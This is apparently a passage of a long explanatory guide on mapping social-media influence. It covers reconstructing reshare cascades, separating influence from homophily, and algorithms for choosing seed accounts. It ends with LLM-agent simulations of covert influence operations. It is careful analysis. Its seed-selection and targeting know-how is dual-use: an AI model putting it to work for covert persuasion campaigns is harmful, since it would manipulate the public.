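Ana's first post about the bus route has few enough reshares to work through by hand. Suppose she posts at noon, Ben reshares at 12:20, Dev at 12:30 and Ella at 12:40. Ana has 600 followers, most of them outside the example, and Ben and Dev have 200 each. The example uses α = 2 and γ = 0.5.

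Ben can only have got the post from Ana, so her probability is 1.

Dev could have got the post from Ana or Ben. Weighting by followers gives Ana 600/800 = 0.75 and Ben 0.25. For recency, Ana's post is 30 minutes old and Ben's is 10, so their weights are 1/900 and 1/100, which gives Ana 0.1 and Ben 0.9. Averaging the two results gives Ana 0.425 and Ben 0.575.

Ella has three possible sources. Weighting them by followers gives Ana 0.6, and Ben and Dev 0.2 each. Weighting them by recency, with delays of 40, 20 and 10 minutes, gives a ratio of 1 : 4 : 16, or about 0.05 for Ana, 0.19 for Ben and 0.76 for Dev. The averages of the two weights are 0.32 for Ana, 0.20 for Ben and 0.48 for Dev.

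Adding up these probabilities gives the average number of reshares each account gets over many draws. The table compares this with the two older approaches and shows the effect of changing γ.

| Account | Naive attribution | Follower graph | γ = 0.25 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3 | 1 | 1.45 | 1.75 | 2.05 |
| Ben | 0 | 2 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| Dev | 0 | 0 | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.34 |
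| Ella | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the example, Dev and Ella both got the post from Ben. The follower graph recovers this because Ben is the only earlier poster either of them follows. The probabilistic method draws the true tree only about 11 percent of the time (0.575 × 0.195), less often than it draws the naive star (14 percent), though it does give Ben some credit. But if X had recommended Ana's post to Ella, the follower graph would have wrongly assigned Ben a 100 percent chance of being her source.

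### How much rankings and segments change

DeVerna and colleagues applied the method to 10,000 Twitter cascades from the week of the 2022 American midterm elections and 4,710 Bluesky cascades from March 2024. They made 100 versions of each resharing network for each of the nine combinations of α and γ, and ranked accounts by total reshares.

They then compared these rankings with the naive one using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was between 0.19 and 0.33 on Twitter and between 0.45 and 0.61 on Bluesky. Cascade size probably explains much of the gap. The Twitter cascades averaged about 19 posts and the Bluesky cascades fewer than 5, and a small cascade has few candidates to choose from.

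Changing α made almost no difference. On Twitter, with γ at 0.25, raising α from 1.1 to 3 lowered the correlation only from 0.20 to 0.19, while raising γ to 0.75 increased it to about 0.32. Anyone mapping influence this way therefore mostly needs to know how much follower counts matter compared with recency, which has no agreed value.

Most accounts, including 91 percent of those on Twitter, gained a little credit from reconstruction, because naive attribution gives none to people who only reshare. Most accounts at the top of the naive ranking lost a lot of credit.

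The top of the list matters most for choosing seeds. The 10 percent overlap among Twitter's top accounts is a Jaccard index, the number of accounts on both lists divided by the number on at least one, so two lists of 100 accounts would share about 18. For lists shorter than the top quarter, the highest overlap the researchers found was about a third, on Bluesky, where two lists of 100 would share about 50. These figures come from the combination of α and γ that differed most from naive attribution. The researchers report similar trends for the other combinations, but the overlap there may be somewhat higher.

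Reconstruction also changed the audience segments. The researchers sorted accounts into communities with the Louvain algorithm, which looks for groups with many links inside them and few between them. Louvain has a random element, so they first ran it repeatedly on the same naive network. Two runs typically agreed about 80 percent on Twitter but only about 60 percent on Bluesky, so Bluesky segments were unstable even before reconstruction. Between the naive and reconstructed networks, typical agreement fell to about 25 percent on Twitter and 30 percent on Bluesky.

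A mapmaker could not detect this from the segments themselves. Very different divisions of the same people all scored about 0.9 on modularity, the usual measure of how cleanly a network divides into groups. Analysts often take a high score as a sign that they have found real communities.

### The news cascades, reconstructed again

DeVerna and colleagues also reanalyzed the rumor cascades of Vosoughi, Roy and Aral. Two thirds of the original 126,000 had no retweets, which left 40,839 usable cascades. Of these, 28,062 had at least three accounts, and so some doubt about who got the post from whom. The researchers reconstructed each cascade 100 times for every combination of α and γ and counted how many links these versions shared with the follower-graph trees.

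For cascades of about 100 accounts or more, the overlap was consistently below 0.2, and with γ at 0.25 it dropped below 0.1. New versions of the same cascade differed from each other in much the same way. Some of that disagreement follows from the design, because the method draws parents at random from a long list of candidates and will rarely draw the same ones twice. The low overlap therefore mostly reflects how little one can infer about any single reshare from follower counts and timing.

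The overall shape of the trees is a fairer test, because random errors in single links can cancel out. The researchers compared depth, maximum breadth and structural virality across ten reconstructions, the nine combinations plus the follower graph. Of 135 comparisons, 122 showed statistically significant differences, and the other 13 were all between combinations with the same γ. With this many cascades, even tiny differences are statistically significant, so the size of a difference is more informative. Between any two of the nine combinations, the share of cascades above a given depth never differed by more than about 15 percentage points. Between the follower graph and the new method, the largest gap was 31 to 37 points.

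Whether follow links are required therefore affects the measured depth more than any setting within the new method, so any claim about how deep false news travels on Twitter depends on that choice. DeVerna and colleagues did not test whether false stories still have deeper trees than true ones after reconstruction, so the original comparison might still hold.

None of this shows that the new method is more accurate than the follower graph, and DeVerna and colleagues don't claim that it is, since they have no record of real exposures. Their method ignores follow links even where those would help, as they do for Ella. But they have shown that different reasonable assumptions lead to different key spreaders and segments. A cautious mapmaker could make many versions of the network and approach only accounts that rank high in most of them. Those accounts are safer choices than the top of the naive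 list, though all the versions could share the same mistake.

### Newer methods and better records

More recent research has mostly kept the older rules. *Simulating Hate Speech Cascades with Multi-LLM Agents* (2026), a study of Bluesky, links each reposter to the most recent earlier reposter they follow, or to the original poster if there is none. This is close to what Goel and colleagues did with data from 2011. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) instead starts from a finished retweet network and extracts trees by moving outward from one account, link by link. The trees gave results consistent with simulations on the same networks, but any wrong attributions in a network carry over to its trees.

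Weibo, a Chinese service similar to X, preserves more of a post's path than some platforms do, because the text of a repost can name the people it passed through. *Tabular Foundation Models for Multi-View Information Cascade Popularity Prediction* (2026) uses these names to reconstruct how 33,455 posts about 148 news events spread, with an average of 271 reposts per post. If B reposts D's post and the text names C and then A, the post went from D to A to C to B. The method doesn't need a follower list, but it works only where the names remain in the text.

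Bluesky may now be recording part of the path too. In July 2025 Bluesky's *More Control Over Your Notifications* announced that users would be told when someone reposts their reposts, which requires some record of which repost a person used. Parakeet, independent software for running a Bluesky service, had added an optional "via" field for reposts a month earlier. The Bluesky data that DeVerna and colleagues used predate both. If the field is public and apps fill it in reliably, researchers could test reconstruction methods against millions of recorded reposts. As on Facebook, though, the records would show only which repost a person clicked, so someone who saw a post from three friends would appear to have got it from one.

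## Telling influence apart from similarity

Even a perfect record of who got each post from whom would not show what people would have done otherwise. Dev may have reshared Ana's first post about the bus route because Ben did, or because Dev rides that bus and would have shared the news wherever it turned up. Or Ben and Dev may both have seen the story on a flyer at the bus stop or in the platform's recommendations. *Direct and Indirect Influence on Likes in Social Media* (2026) lists homophily (the tendency of similar people to connect) and exposure through the platform as confounding factors in observational studies, which record what people do without intervening.

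The right campaign depends on which explanation is true. If Ben influenced Dev, persuading Ben also persuades Dev. If he didn't, the campaign should skip Ben and write to everyone who rides the bus.

### Why more data doesn't help

Suppose a tenth of the people in Ana's town ride the bus. One in five riders reshares her post, nobody else does, and nobody influences anyone else. Everyone has the same number of links, and nine in ten of a rider's links lead to other riders.

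Consider a linked pair chosen at random. If the first person reshared, that person is a rider, so the second is a rider with probability 0.9 and reshares with probability 0.9 × 0.2, or 18 percent. If the first person didn't reshare, the second reshares less than 2 percent of the time. One person is therefore almost 11 times as likely to reshare when the other does, even though nobody in the town influences anyone else.

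Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, proved that the problem is general. In their model, people have hidden traits that affect both whom they link to and what they do. With arrows running from cause to effect, this connects Ben and Dev as follows:

Ben's post ← Ben's traits → link ← Dev's traits → Dev's later post

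Ben's post is a clue to Ben's traits. Because Ben and Dev are linked, Ben's traits are a clue to Dev's, which help predict Dev's post. So Ben's post predicts Dev's whether or not it influenced Dev. Adding a third person, accounting for earlier posts or assuming that all the relationships between variables are linear doesn't remove this association.

The inference would be valid under the assumption that the mapmaker has recorded either every trait that affects the behavior or every trait that affects who links to whom. In the example, bus riding is the only such trait. Among linked pairs of riders, the second person reshares 20 percent of the time whether or not the first one did, so the false influence disappears.

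The data alone can't confirm the assumption, so judging whether it holds takes knowledge of the subject. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) considers it unrealistic for most available network data, since detailed records of the traits that shape friendships are expensive to collect. Linked people also tend to share surroundings, such as the bus stop with the flyer, and the mapmaker has to account for those separately.

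Some researchers have used one-way friendships to try to separate influence from similarity. Nicholas Christakis and James Fowler, who argued in 2007 that obesity spreads among friends, compared the friends people named with the friends who named them. If a person's weight could be predicted from the friends they named but not from the friends who named them, similarity seemed an unlikely explanation, since it should work in both directions. Shalizi and Thomas tested this reasoning by simulating networks of 400 people with no influence, in which people preferred to name friends with middling traits. The comparison still pointed toward influence in about 77 percent of 5,000 runs, while an unbiased test would have done so in about 50 percent. Analysts may be tempted to use the same test on X, where many follows are one-way.

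### The size of the error in a messaging network

In *Distinguishing influence-based contagion from homophily-driven diffusion in dynamic networks*, Aral, Muchnik and Sundararajan (2009) measured how much of an apparent contagion came from similarity. They used data on 27.4 million users of Yahoo's instant messenger in the months after the company launched a mobile service, Yahoo! Go, in 2007. Adoption looked contagious because the share of contacts who had adopted the service was five times as high for adopters as for non-adopters, and friends often adopted within two days of each other.

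The researchers paired each user who had an adopter friend with one who had none but was equally likely to have one, based on 46 characteristics such as location, phone type and the kinds of pages they read. In the first two-week comparison, users with an adopter friend were about 9 times as likely to adopt as randomly chosen users, but only about 3 times as likely as their matches. For users with four or more adopter friends, the random comparison gave an estimate 7 times as large as the matched one.

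Similarity explained just over half of the adoptions by users with a friend who had adopted. Influence explains at most the remaining 49.8 percent, because matching users on the 46 traits cannot remove the effects of similarity in unrelated traits or of an advertisement that two friends both saw.

The overestimate was largest soon after the launch, when adopters were most alike. Similarity also explained much of why people adopted close together in time, which methods such as NetInf treat as evidence of a link between them.

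### Hiding links at random

When President Kennedy was assassinated, about half the respondents in one study heard the news from another person. In *The Role of Social Networks in Information Diffusion*, Bakshy, Marlow and colleagues (2012) point out that all of them would have heard it soon anyway. To find out what would happen without a friend passing on the information, they ran an experiment on 253 million Facebook users.

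For seven weeks in 2010, Facebook randomly selected pairs of a user and a web link, and hid the link from that user's feed whenever a friend shared it. A comparison group saw their friends' links as usual. Because the assignment was random, the two groups were equally similar to their friends, so the difference between them came from seeing the links in the feed.

People who saw a friend's link shared it 0.191 percent of the time, about 7.4 times the 0.025 percent rate when Facebook hid the link. They also shared it sooner, typically 6 hours after the friend instead of 20.

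The hidden links also show how closely similarity can look like influence. People who had not seen their friends' link in the feed still tended to share it at around the same time, and they were more likely to share it when more of their friends had.

Frequent contact was also a misleading sign of influence. Among people who saw the link, those who had received three comments from the friend in the previous three months were 2.8 times as likely to share it as those who had received none. Among people from whom Facebook hid the link, they were 3.8 times as likely. Contact therefore predicted shared sources better than it predicted influence. Close friends had more effect individually, but most of the total effect came from weak ties, which are far more numerous.

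The experiment measured sharing, not persuasion, and a feed can increase sharing just by bringing a link to someone's attention. Friends could also pass on hidden links by email or in conversation, so influence may have caused some of the sharing in the hidden group too.

### How much adjustment recovers

In *Bias and high-dimensional adjustment in observational studies of peer effects*, Eckles and Bakshy (2017) used the experiment to evaluate observational methods. They replaced the randomly chosen comparison group with ordinary users who had not seen the links, as an observational study would. Then they used increasingly detailed data to estimate each user's chance of seeing a link, and compared users with similar chances.

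| Data used for adjustment | Estimated effect of seeing the link on sharing | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5 times as likely | 320% |
| Age and gender | 22.4 times | 231% |
| Age, gender and Facebook activity | 20.0 times | 195% |
| The same, plus past sharing from 3,703 other sites | 11.6 times | 71% |
| Age, gender, activity and past sharing from the same site | 8.8 times | 29% |
| All of the above | 7.4 times | 10% |
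| Randomized experiment | 6.8 times | none |

Age and gender barely reduce the error. Adding one well-chosen variable to the basic data, how often someone had shared links from the same site in the previous six months, removes 91 percent of the original error. The full set of about 3,700 variables removes 97 percent. This is encouraging for people mapping influence, because public posts contain a similar history. However, Facebook also knew who had seen each link, and outsiders don't have that information.

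Adjustment worked much less well for sites that few people had shared before. All the observational estimates for these sites remained badly biased because there was little sharing history to adjust for. A new hashtag, candidate or rumor poses the same problem.

The 320 percent error is in a ratio. The unadjusted method overestimated the number of additional shares by only 13 percent, at 0.126 per hundred exposures compared with 0.111 in the experiment. Few people share a link that hasn't appeared in their feed, so on average it is fairly safe to credit the feed with a share that follows exposure. The feed's effect varies widely, though, and Bakshy and colleagues found that its relative effect was smallest for links that many of a person's friends had shared.

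### Influential people and susceptible people

A ranked list needs to show who has more influence. Aral and Walker studied this with a Facebook app for film fans in *Identifying Influential and Susceptible Members of Social Networks* (2012). When one of the app's 7,730 users took an action such as rating a film, the app notified randomly chosen friends of that user. It sent 41,686 notifications in 44 days, and 976 friends adopted the app.

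Aral and Walker modeled how quickly friends adopted, with separate terms for how likely they were to adopt without a notification, for influence (how much the sender's traits strengthened a notification's effect), and for susceptibility (how much the recipient's traits did). Users over 31 were 51 percent more influential than those under 18, and men were 49 percent more influential than women. Married people were the least susceptible.

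The researchers then used these estimates to score 12 million Facebook users. Almost nobody was both highly influential and highly susceptible, and influential people had friends of about average susceptibility. So a campaign can't reliably predict how easily Dev can be influenced from Ben's influence, and it needs to know both. Influential people are also unlikely to pick up a message from their friends, which is a reason to approach them directly.

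These scores came from age, gender and relationship status, so two people with the same profile got the same score. With only 976 adoptions, the estimated differences between groups are also imprecise. Because the app chose the recipients and the wording, the experiment did not measure whether a person knows whom to tell and how, two skills that may make someone influential. Aral and Walker warn that the results apply to one product and do not show who is influential in general.

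### An automated influence score

Most mapmakers can't randomize anyone's feed. Smith, Kao and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic detection of influential actors in disinformation networks*, made one of the most ambitious attempts to estimate influence without doing so. They tested their system on the 2017 French presidential election. It has five steps:

1. Software collected 28.9 million tweets from about a million accounts in the 30 days before the election.
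2. A topic model grouped words that occur together, and analysts picked out topics of interest, such as unsubstantiated financial allegations against Emmanuel Macron.
3. A classifier scored how closely each account resembled known influence-operation accounts.
4. Retweets served as links between the accounts that spread a topic.
5. A causal model estimated each account's impact.

The impact of account j is

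ζ_j = (1/N) × Σ_i [Y_i(j is a source) − Y_i(j is not)]

where N is the number of accounts in the network and Y_i is the number of tweets account i posts on the topic. Only one of the two values can ever occur, so a statistical model predicts the other. It predicts an account's tweets from whether the account is a source, how much it was exposed to other sources (with less effect at each further step through the network), and traits including its popularity and community.

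The estimate is causal only if those traits account for any connection between the retweet network and how much people would have tweeted anyway. This is a version of the rescuing assumption. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that such connections are common, and adjust for popularity and community to remove them. But Shalizi and Thomas had already concluded that adjusting for communities inferred from a network generally doesn't remove the problem. Two people in the same community can still differ in how much they care about tax evasion.

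@Pamela_Moore13, a fake account run by Russia's Internet Research Agency, had one of the highest impact scores. It scored 1.65, against 1.55 for the Russian broadcaster RT America, which had seven times as many followers, and 0.41 for an ordinary account with similar activity. Taken literally, a score of 1.65 means 1.65 extra tweets for each of the 1,897 accounts in the English-language network, so @Pamela_Moore13 would have caused about 3,100 extra tweets by posting 10. Smith and colleagues support their results with reports from Congress and journalists, which confirm who ran some of the accounts and that others were prominent, but not how many tweets they caused.

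The system's reported 96 percent precision and 79 percent recall are for the classifier in step 3. Precision is the share of flagged accounts that were labeled as part of an influence operation, and recall is the share of labeled accounts that the classifier flagged. The labels came partly from 3,151 accounts that Twitter had disclosed and partly from the researchers' own rules about suspicious behavior. Those rules marked roughly 30 percent of the election-related training accounts as suspicious. When the researchers tried to judge 100 of these accounts by hand, they could decide on only 55. The results were similar when the researchers left the rule-labeled positives out of the test.

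For the French-language network, Smith and colleagues had no true labels, so they counted everyone in the communities spreading the allegations as an operator, including Macron's sincere critics. By that standard, precision was 82 to 85 percent, compared with 63 percent for random guessing. Neither test measured the accuracy of the impact scores.

### Adjusting for what people write

Like other past behavior, the text of old posts should help reveal users' hidden traits, and language models can now process it in bulk. *Political Narratives in the 2024 Moldovan Presidential Election* (2026) uses this approach to estimate whether political stances spread between users. A multilingual model turns sentences into embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar when the sentences have similar meanings. A method called ProEmb uses the embeddings as stand-ins for hidden traits and estimates how likely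 a post is to express a stance with and without earlier exposure. Because platforms don't release exposure logs, the researchers infer exposure from users' interactions.

This approach doesn't require the mapmaker to have recorded every relevant trait, but it does assume that people's posts reveal enough about those traits. That assumption is more plausible for people who post often than for those who rarely do. Timing also matters. If Ben persuaded Dev last month, Dev's posts since then partly reflect Ben's influence, so adjusting for them would remove some of the effect the mapmaker wants to measure.

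Other researchers infer hidden traits from people's positions in the network. *Estimating peer effects in noisy, low-rank networks via network smoothing* (2026) tried this on a network of 153 people. Adjusting for the inferred traits changed the estimates of influence, and the paper concludes that influence and similarity remain hard to separate. *Identification and estimation of causal peer effects using instrumental variables* (2025) instead relies on something that changes one person's behavior and can affect a second person only through the first. A broken phone that keeps Ben offline for a week might qualify, but such accidents are rare and hard to find in public data.

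### Correcting a ranked list

Similarity inflates some accounts' measured influence by a larger proportion than others', which can distort the ranking. Suppose two accounts each get 100 reshares for a post about a bus route. The first writes for bus riders, and 60 of the people who reshared its post would have shared the news anyway. The second has a mixed audience, and only 10 would have. The first account therefore added 40 reshares and the second added 90, but a count of reshares ranks them equally.

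The Yahoo and Facebook results suggest that a list is likely to overrate accounts that are early to a story, have followers who closely resemble them, or mainly reach people they already talk to often. For established topics, a mapmaker can partly correct for this by giving less credit for reshares from people who regularly share material from the same source. New topics have little history to use, so the order of the list is less reliable. If a campaign can afford it, a randomized test gives better evidence than refining the scores. The campaign contacts a random selection of the top candidates, then compares what happens around them with what happens around the top candidates it didn't contact.

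## Algorithms that choose whom to reach first

Once a campaign has a map of the network, it must decide which accounts to approach first. It can rank accounts by their position in the network and pick the highest-ranked, or it can model how messages spread and search for the starting accounts, called seeds, from which a message would spread furthest.

### What position scores assume

Zaman and Chen note that most position scores began as intuitive rules of thumb. Each one suits a particular kind of spread.

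| Score | How it ranks an account | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Number of links (degree) | Counts its followers or resharers | Only the first step matters, and all followers are worth the same |
| H-index | Finds the largest h for which h of its contacts have at least h links each | Well-connected contacts matter, but nothing beyond them does |
| Closeness | Averages its distance to everyone else | Messages take the shortest route and don't die out on the way |
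| PageRank | Measures how often someone following links at random would land on it | Readers divide their attention equally among the accounts they follow |
| k-core | Finds the largest k at which it survives the filter that Ware and Siebenaller used | Messages spread best from densely connected groups |

PageRank, which Google's founders developed to rank web pages, also gives different results depending on which way the links point. If links run from follower to followed, it finds accounts that important people follow. If they run the other way, it favors people who follow many accounts, who may read a lot but spread little of it.

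All five scores rate accounts one at a time, so they ignore overlap between seeds. The problem is worst with k-core, because the accounts in the innermost core are closely linked to one another.

### Two models of spread

David Kempe, Jon Kleinberg and Éva Tardos turned seed selection into a precise problem in *Maximizing the Spread of Influence through a Social Network* (2003). Most later research has kept the two models they used.

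In the independent cascade model, the seeds start out active, meaning they have posted the message. Each newly active account gets one chance to activate each inactive follower, and succeeds with a fixed probability for that link. The cascade ends when a round activates nobody.

In the linear threshold model, each person gives a weight to every account they follow, and the weights add up to at most 1. A person becomes active when the total weight of the active accounts they follow reaches that person's threshold. Since nobody knows the thresholds, the model draws each one at random between 0 and 1.

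The best seed can depend on the passing probability as much as on the network. Suppose account A has 10 followers, who have no followers. Account B has only 6 followers, but each of them has 10 followers, with no overlap. If every link has passing probability p, seeding A activates 10p other people on average. Seeding B activates an average of 6p followers and 60p² of their followers, because the message has to pass through two links to reach the second group. B is therefore the better seed only if p is greater than 1/15.

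| Passing probability | People A activates | People B activates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| 0.20 | 2.00 | 3.60 |

The two are equal when 10p = 6p + 60p², which gives p = 1/15, or about 0.067. Below that, counting followers picks the better seed.

Real passing probabilities are often far below that level. In the Facebook experiment by Bakshy and colleagues, people shared a link they had seen from a friend 0.191 percent of the time. At that rate, the second step adds less than 2 percent to B's reach, and A is clearly the better choice. The figure averages over all kinds of links, so an unusually catchy message could favor B, but the campaign would have to know this in advance and couldn't learn it from a map of who follows whom.

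### Why picking seeds one at a time works

There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose which 10 of 1,000 accounts to reach first. Kempe and his coworkers proved that finding the best group is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm can do it quickly on every network. They also proved that a simple greedy algorithm does reasonably well. It picks the account with the largest expected spread, then the account that would add most to that spread, and continues until it has picked the required number.

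The proof relies on diminishing returns, which mathematicians call submodularity. The more seeds a campaign already has, the less any further seed adds. In the bus example, suppose the news passes along each follow link with probability 0.5. Seeding Ben alone activates 2 people on average, counting Ben himself. If Ana is already a seed, Ben has a 50 percent chance of getting the news from her anyway, so adding him gains only 1 person on average.

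This always holds in the independent cascade model because chance can be settled in advance by tossing a coin for every link and deleting the links that fail. Each seed then activates everyone it can reach along the remaining links. Extra seeds can only enlarge the group already reached, so they never increase the number of people the next seed would add. Since this is true for every set of coin tosses, it is true on average.

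The size of the guarantee follows from diminishing returns. Let OPT be the expected spread of the best possible group of K seeds, and let X be the spread of the seeds chosen so far. Adding all K of the best seeds would raise the total to at least OPT, so at least one of them must add (OPT − X)/K or more by itself. The greedy algorithm picks the account that adds most, so every pick closes at least 1/K of the remaining gap. After K picks the gap is at most

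(1 − 1/K)^K × OPT ≤ OPT/e

Greedy selection is guaranteed to achieve at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of the best possible spread, and it usually does better. The guarantee holds only for the network and passing probabilities given to the algorithm.

### Sampling backwards

The greedy algorithm has to calculate how far each group of seeds would spread a message. Požar (2026), in *Highly Scalable Influence Maximization*, proves that calculating this exactly is intractable in general, even if messages travel only three steps. The calculation is easy if they travel only two. ChatGPT contributed to the proof of the three-step result.

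Kempe and his coworkers estimated spread by simulating cascades. According to *Placing Degree Scales After LayerNorm* (2026), each estimate usually takes 100 to 10,000 simulations. With 10,000 per estimate, choosing 20 seeds from a million accounts by checking every candidate for each seed would take about 200 billion simulations.

In 2014 Christian Borgs and three coworkers found a much faster way, which starts from the people a message might reach.

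1. Pick an account at random, say Dev.
2. Look at the accounts Dev follows. For each one, toss a coin weighted by the link's passing probability, and keep the account if the toss succeeds. Suppose this keeps Ben.
3. Do the same for the accounts Ben follows, and continue until no toss succeeds. If the toss for Ana fails, the result is a set containing Dev and Ben, the two people whose posts would have reached Dev this time.
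4. Repeat from many random starting accounts.
5. Choose the account that appears in the most sets as the first seed. Discard those sets, choose the account that appears in the most remaining sets, and so on.

This works because the chance that a random set contains at least one seed equals the seeds' expected spread divided by the number of accounts. If an account appears in 3 percent of the sets in a network of a million, its expected spread is about 30,000 accounts. The algorithm uses the same sets to evaluate every candidate instead of running new simulations for each one. With enough sets, the result is almost certain to come within a small chosen margin of the 63 percent guarantee.

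Backward sampling slows down when messages spread easily, because each sampled set can then include a large part of the network. Požar tested 19 algorithm variants in 263 combinations of network, passing probabilities and number of seeds. IMM, a well-known backward sampling algorithm, finished within the memory and sampling limits in only 125 of those combinations.

ALE, a method that needs less computation, performed surprisingly well. It computes the Bonacich score from the bus example, with passing probabilities as the weights, and stops after three steps. It typically took less than a hundredth of a second, and in 209 of the 263 tests it beat a degree-based rule that allows for overlap between seeds. A slower, related method, IPL, typically came within 0.7 percent of the best method that finished. Neither has a guarantee like the greedy algorithm's, but the results leave little room for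 more elaborate methods to do better under these models.

### When one exposure is not enough

In the independent cascade model, a single exposure can be enough. That is plausible for news about a bus route but less so for joining a protest, which is risky to do alone. *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties* (2007), by Damon Centola and Michael Macy, uses the term "complex contagion" for behavior that people adopt only after contact with several adopters. People may want confirmation that a claim is credible, that others approve of the behavior, or that enough people will take part to make it worthwhile.

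Although a single link between two distant communities is enough to pass on news, a behavior that requires two sources won't spread across it because the person at the far end hears from only one. Such behaviors, called complex contagions, need wide bridges, meaning several overlapping links between the same groups.

The best seeds also change if everyone needs to see a message from two people before passing it on. Two celebrities with a million followers each but none in common would get nobody to pass it on, while two neighbors with the same 10 followers would get all 10 to do so. Spreading seeds out to avoid overlap would therefore be the wrong choice.

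The greedy guarantee also fails here because returns increase. The first neighbor activates no followers and the second activates 10, so an algorithm that looks only one seed ahead finds no gain from picking the first. The linear threshold model avoids this problem only because its thresholds are random. Someone who gives two friends a weight of 0.5 each has a 50 percent chance of acting after the first friend does and is certain to act after both do, so on average the second friend adds no more than the first. The model therefore includes social reinforcement but leaves out the case that matters most here, in which nearly everyone needs at least two sources.

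In *Topological Measures for Identifying and Predicting the Spread of Complex Contagions* (2021), Douglas Guilbeault and Centola proposed a replacement for the usual position scores. They measured distance only along bridges wide enough to carry the behavior, and ranked people by how much of the network each could reach that way. They supported the measure with data on microfinance uptake in 43 Indian villages.

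Ordinary resharing may not need this correction. *SP-GCRL* (Niu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) fitted curves for how the chance of a repost changes with repeated exposure in six data sets. The gains were mostly diminishing, and in one data set the effect leveled off at around six exposures. The data are observational, so people who saw a post more often may also have been more interested in it. Still, a campaign that only wants reshares has less reason to cluster its seeds than one that wants people to turn up at a council meeting.

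### Methods that learn to choose

Since about 2017, researchers have trained neural networks to pick seeds. A graph neural network starts with a few numbers for each account, such as its number of links. Each layer combines an account's numbers with those of its neighbors, so after two layers the numbers reflect all accounts within two links. A final step turns each account's numbers into a score.

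Ahmadi, Shirazi and Bahrak (2026), in *Graph Neural Networks for Influence Maximization in Social Networks*, trained a two-layer graph neural network on 12,000 artificial graphs of 10 to 40 nodes. It scores all accounts in one pass and is up to 55 times faster than conventional search methods. However, it looks for the smallest group of accounts that together link to everyone else, which assumes that a message always reaches the chosen accounts' direct contacts and never goes any further.

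Reinforcement learning instead picks seeds one at a time and rewards each choice by how much simulated spread it adds. Niu and colleagues combined this with a graph neural network and tested it on eight networks after deleting half the links at random. Their method had the highest spread on all of them, but its lead was often small. On a network of politicians' pages, it beat the next-best method by about 14 percent with 10 seeds and by 0.5 percent with 50. On another network, Advogato, it reached about 3,700 accounts with either 10 seeds or 50, which made that network a poor test for comparing good methods.

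Niu and colleagues did not compare their method with a degree-based rule. The only traditional method they tested was PageRank, which often did worse than random selection. With 10 seeds on the politicians' network, PageRank reached 18 accounts, random selection reached 53, and the new method reached 2,988. Because PageRank was such a weak baseline, the comparison provides little evidence about whether a campaign needs a neural network.

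Researchers have recently used language models to design these algorithms. In *Network World Models as Environments for Algorithm Design on Complex Systems*, Alagharu, Pu and colleagues (2026) gave a coding agent a library of classical methods and had it write and revise programs for choosing seeds. A graph neural network that imitates the spreading process scored each program. It also estimated each seed's contribution and the effect of swapping one seed for another. A new program replaced the old one only if its advantage was larger than the random variation between simulations.

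The table shows the average percentage of the network that each method activated under the independent cascade model. DegreeDiscount ranks accounts by their number of links, giving less credit for links to accounts already chosen as seeds. DeepIM is an earlier neural method.

| Method | 1,589 accounts, 1% seeds | 1,589 accounts, 20% seeds | Digg (116,893 accounts), 1% seeds | Digg, 20% seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
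| DegreeDiscount | 8.3 | 55.0 | 26.0 | 60.0 |
| IMM | 8.7 | 59.2 | 25.9 | 55.7 |
| DeepIM | 4.8 | 45.8 | did not finish | did not finish |
| Coding agent's program | 8.9 | 60.1 | 30.4 | 69.4 |

Across both spread models and all budgets, the agent's programs beat DegreeDiscount by 0.6 to 5 percentage points on the small network and by 4 to 13 points on Digg, a social news site. When every method could choose seeds in stages and see the results so far, the programs' lead on Digg over a degree-based rule was smaller, at 0.4 to 4.3 points.

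It is also odd that IMM, which has a guarantee, did slightly worse than DegreeDiscount on Digg. In Požar's tests, the IMM runs that finished were usually within a fraction of a percent of the best alternatives. The classical methods may therefore have had unfavorable settings on Digg, which would make the agent's lead look larger than it is.

DeepIM did worse than the degree-based rule at every budget on the small network, and Požar could not reproduce its published performance. Weak comparisons are a wider problem in this research. *Placing Degree Scales After LayerNorm* reports an advantage over greedy selection but also states that its greedy algorithm used only 10 simulated cascades per estimate. On the related problem of choosing as many accounts as possible with no links between them, a simple greedy method beat the paper's learned method by 11 to 23 percent.

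### Spread that nobody observed

In all these benchmarks, "spread" is simulated. Požar, for example, gave the algorithms a network with invented probabilities of a message passing from one person to another, then scored their seeds by simulating 10,000 cascades with the same probabilities. This is a fair test of how well an algorithm solves the problem it is given, but it would take a trial with real people to show whether the chosen people would spread a real message further than others would.

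The invented probabilities are also high. A common choice is 1 divided by the number of accounts a person follows. In Požar's artificial networks, where people follow about eight accounts on average, a typical passing probability is therefore about one in eight. The sharing rate in the Facebook experiment was less than one sixtieth of that. With such high probabilities, 1 percent of Digg's accounts can activate a quarter of the network. By comparison, two thirds of the Twitter rumor cascades that Vosoughi, Roy and Aral collected had no retweets.

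High probabilities favor elaborate algorithms because most of the spread then happens several steps from the seeds, where counting followers doesn't help. In the example with accounts A and B, B becomes the better seed at a probability well below one in eight but far above the Facebook rate. The published gains over degree-based rules may therefore be larger than a campaign would get with ordinary posts.

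The seed budgets are unrealistic too. One percent of the Digg network is about 1,170 people, and 20 percent is more than 23,000. A campaign that has to talk to each seed will be closer to 1 percent, where the gains in the table are smallest.

### Populations of language-model agents

Some researchers have replaced passing probabilities with simulated people. Each account gets a persona and a feed, and a language model decides what the account does. This looks more realistic than random draws, but the results still depend on assumptions, some of which are hidden in the language model's training.

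*IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these studies, simulated influence operations on populations of 10,000 civilians. It ran 13 matched pairs of simulations for each of two campaigns, with 1,000 covert operators in one simulation of each pair and none in the other. On a scale from 0 to 10, the operators raised trust in Russia and support for eating insects by 0.13 each, and lowered trust in public institutions by 0.34.

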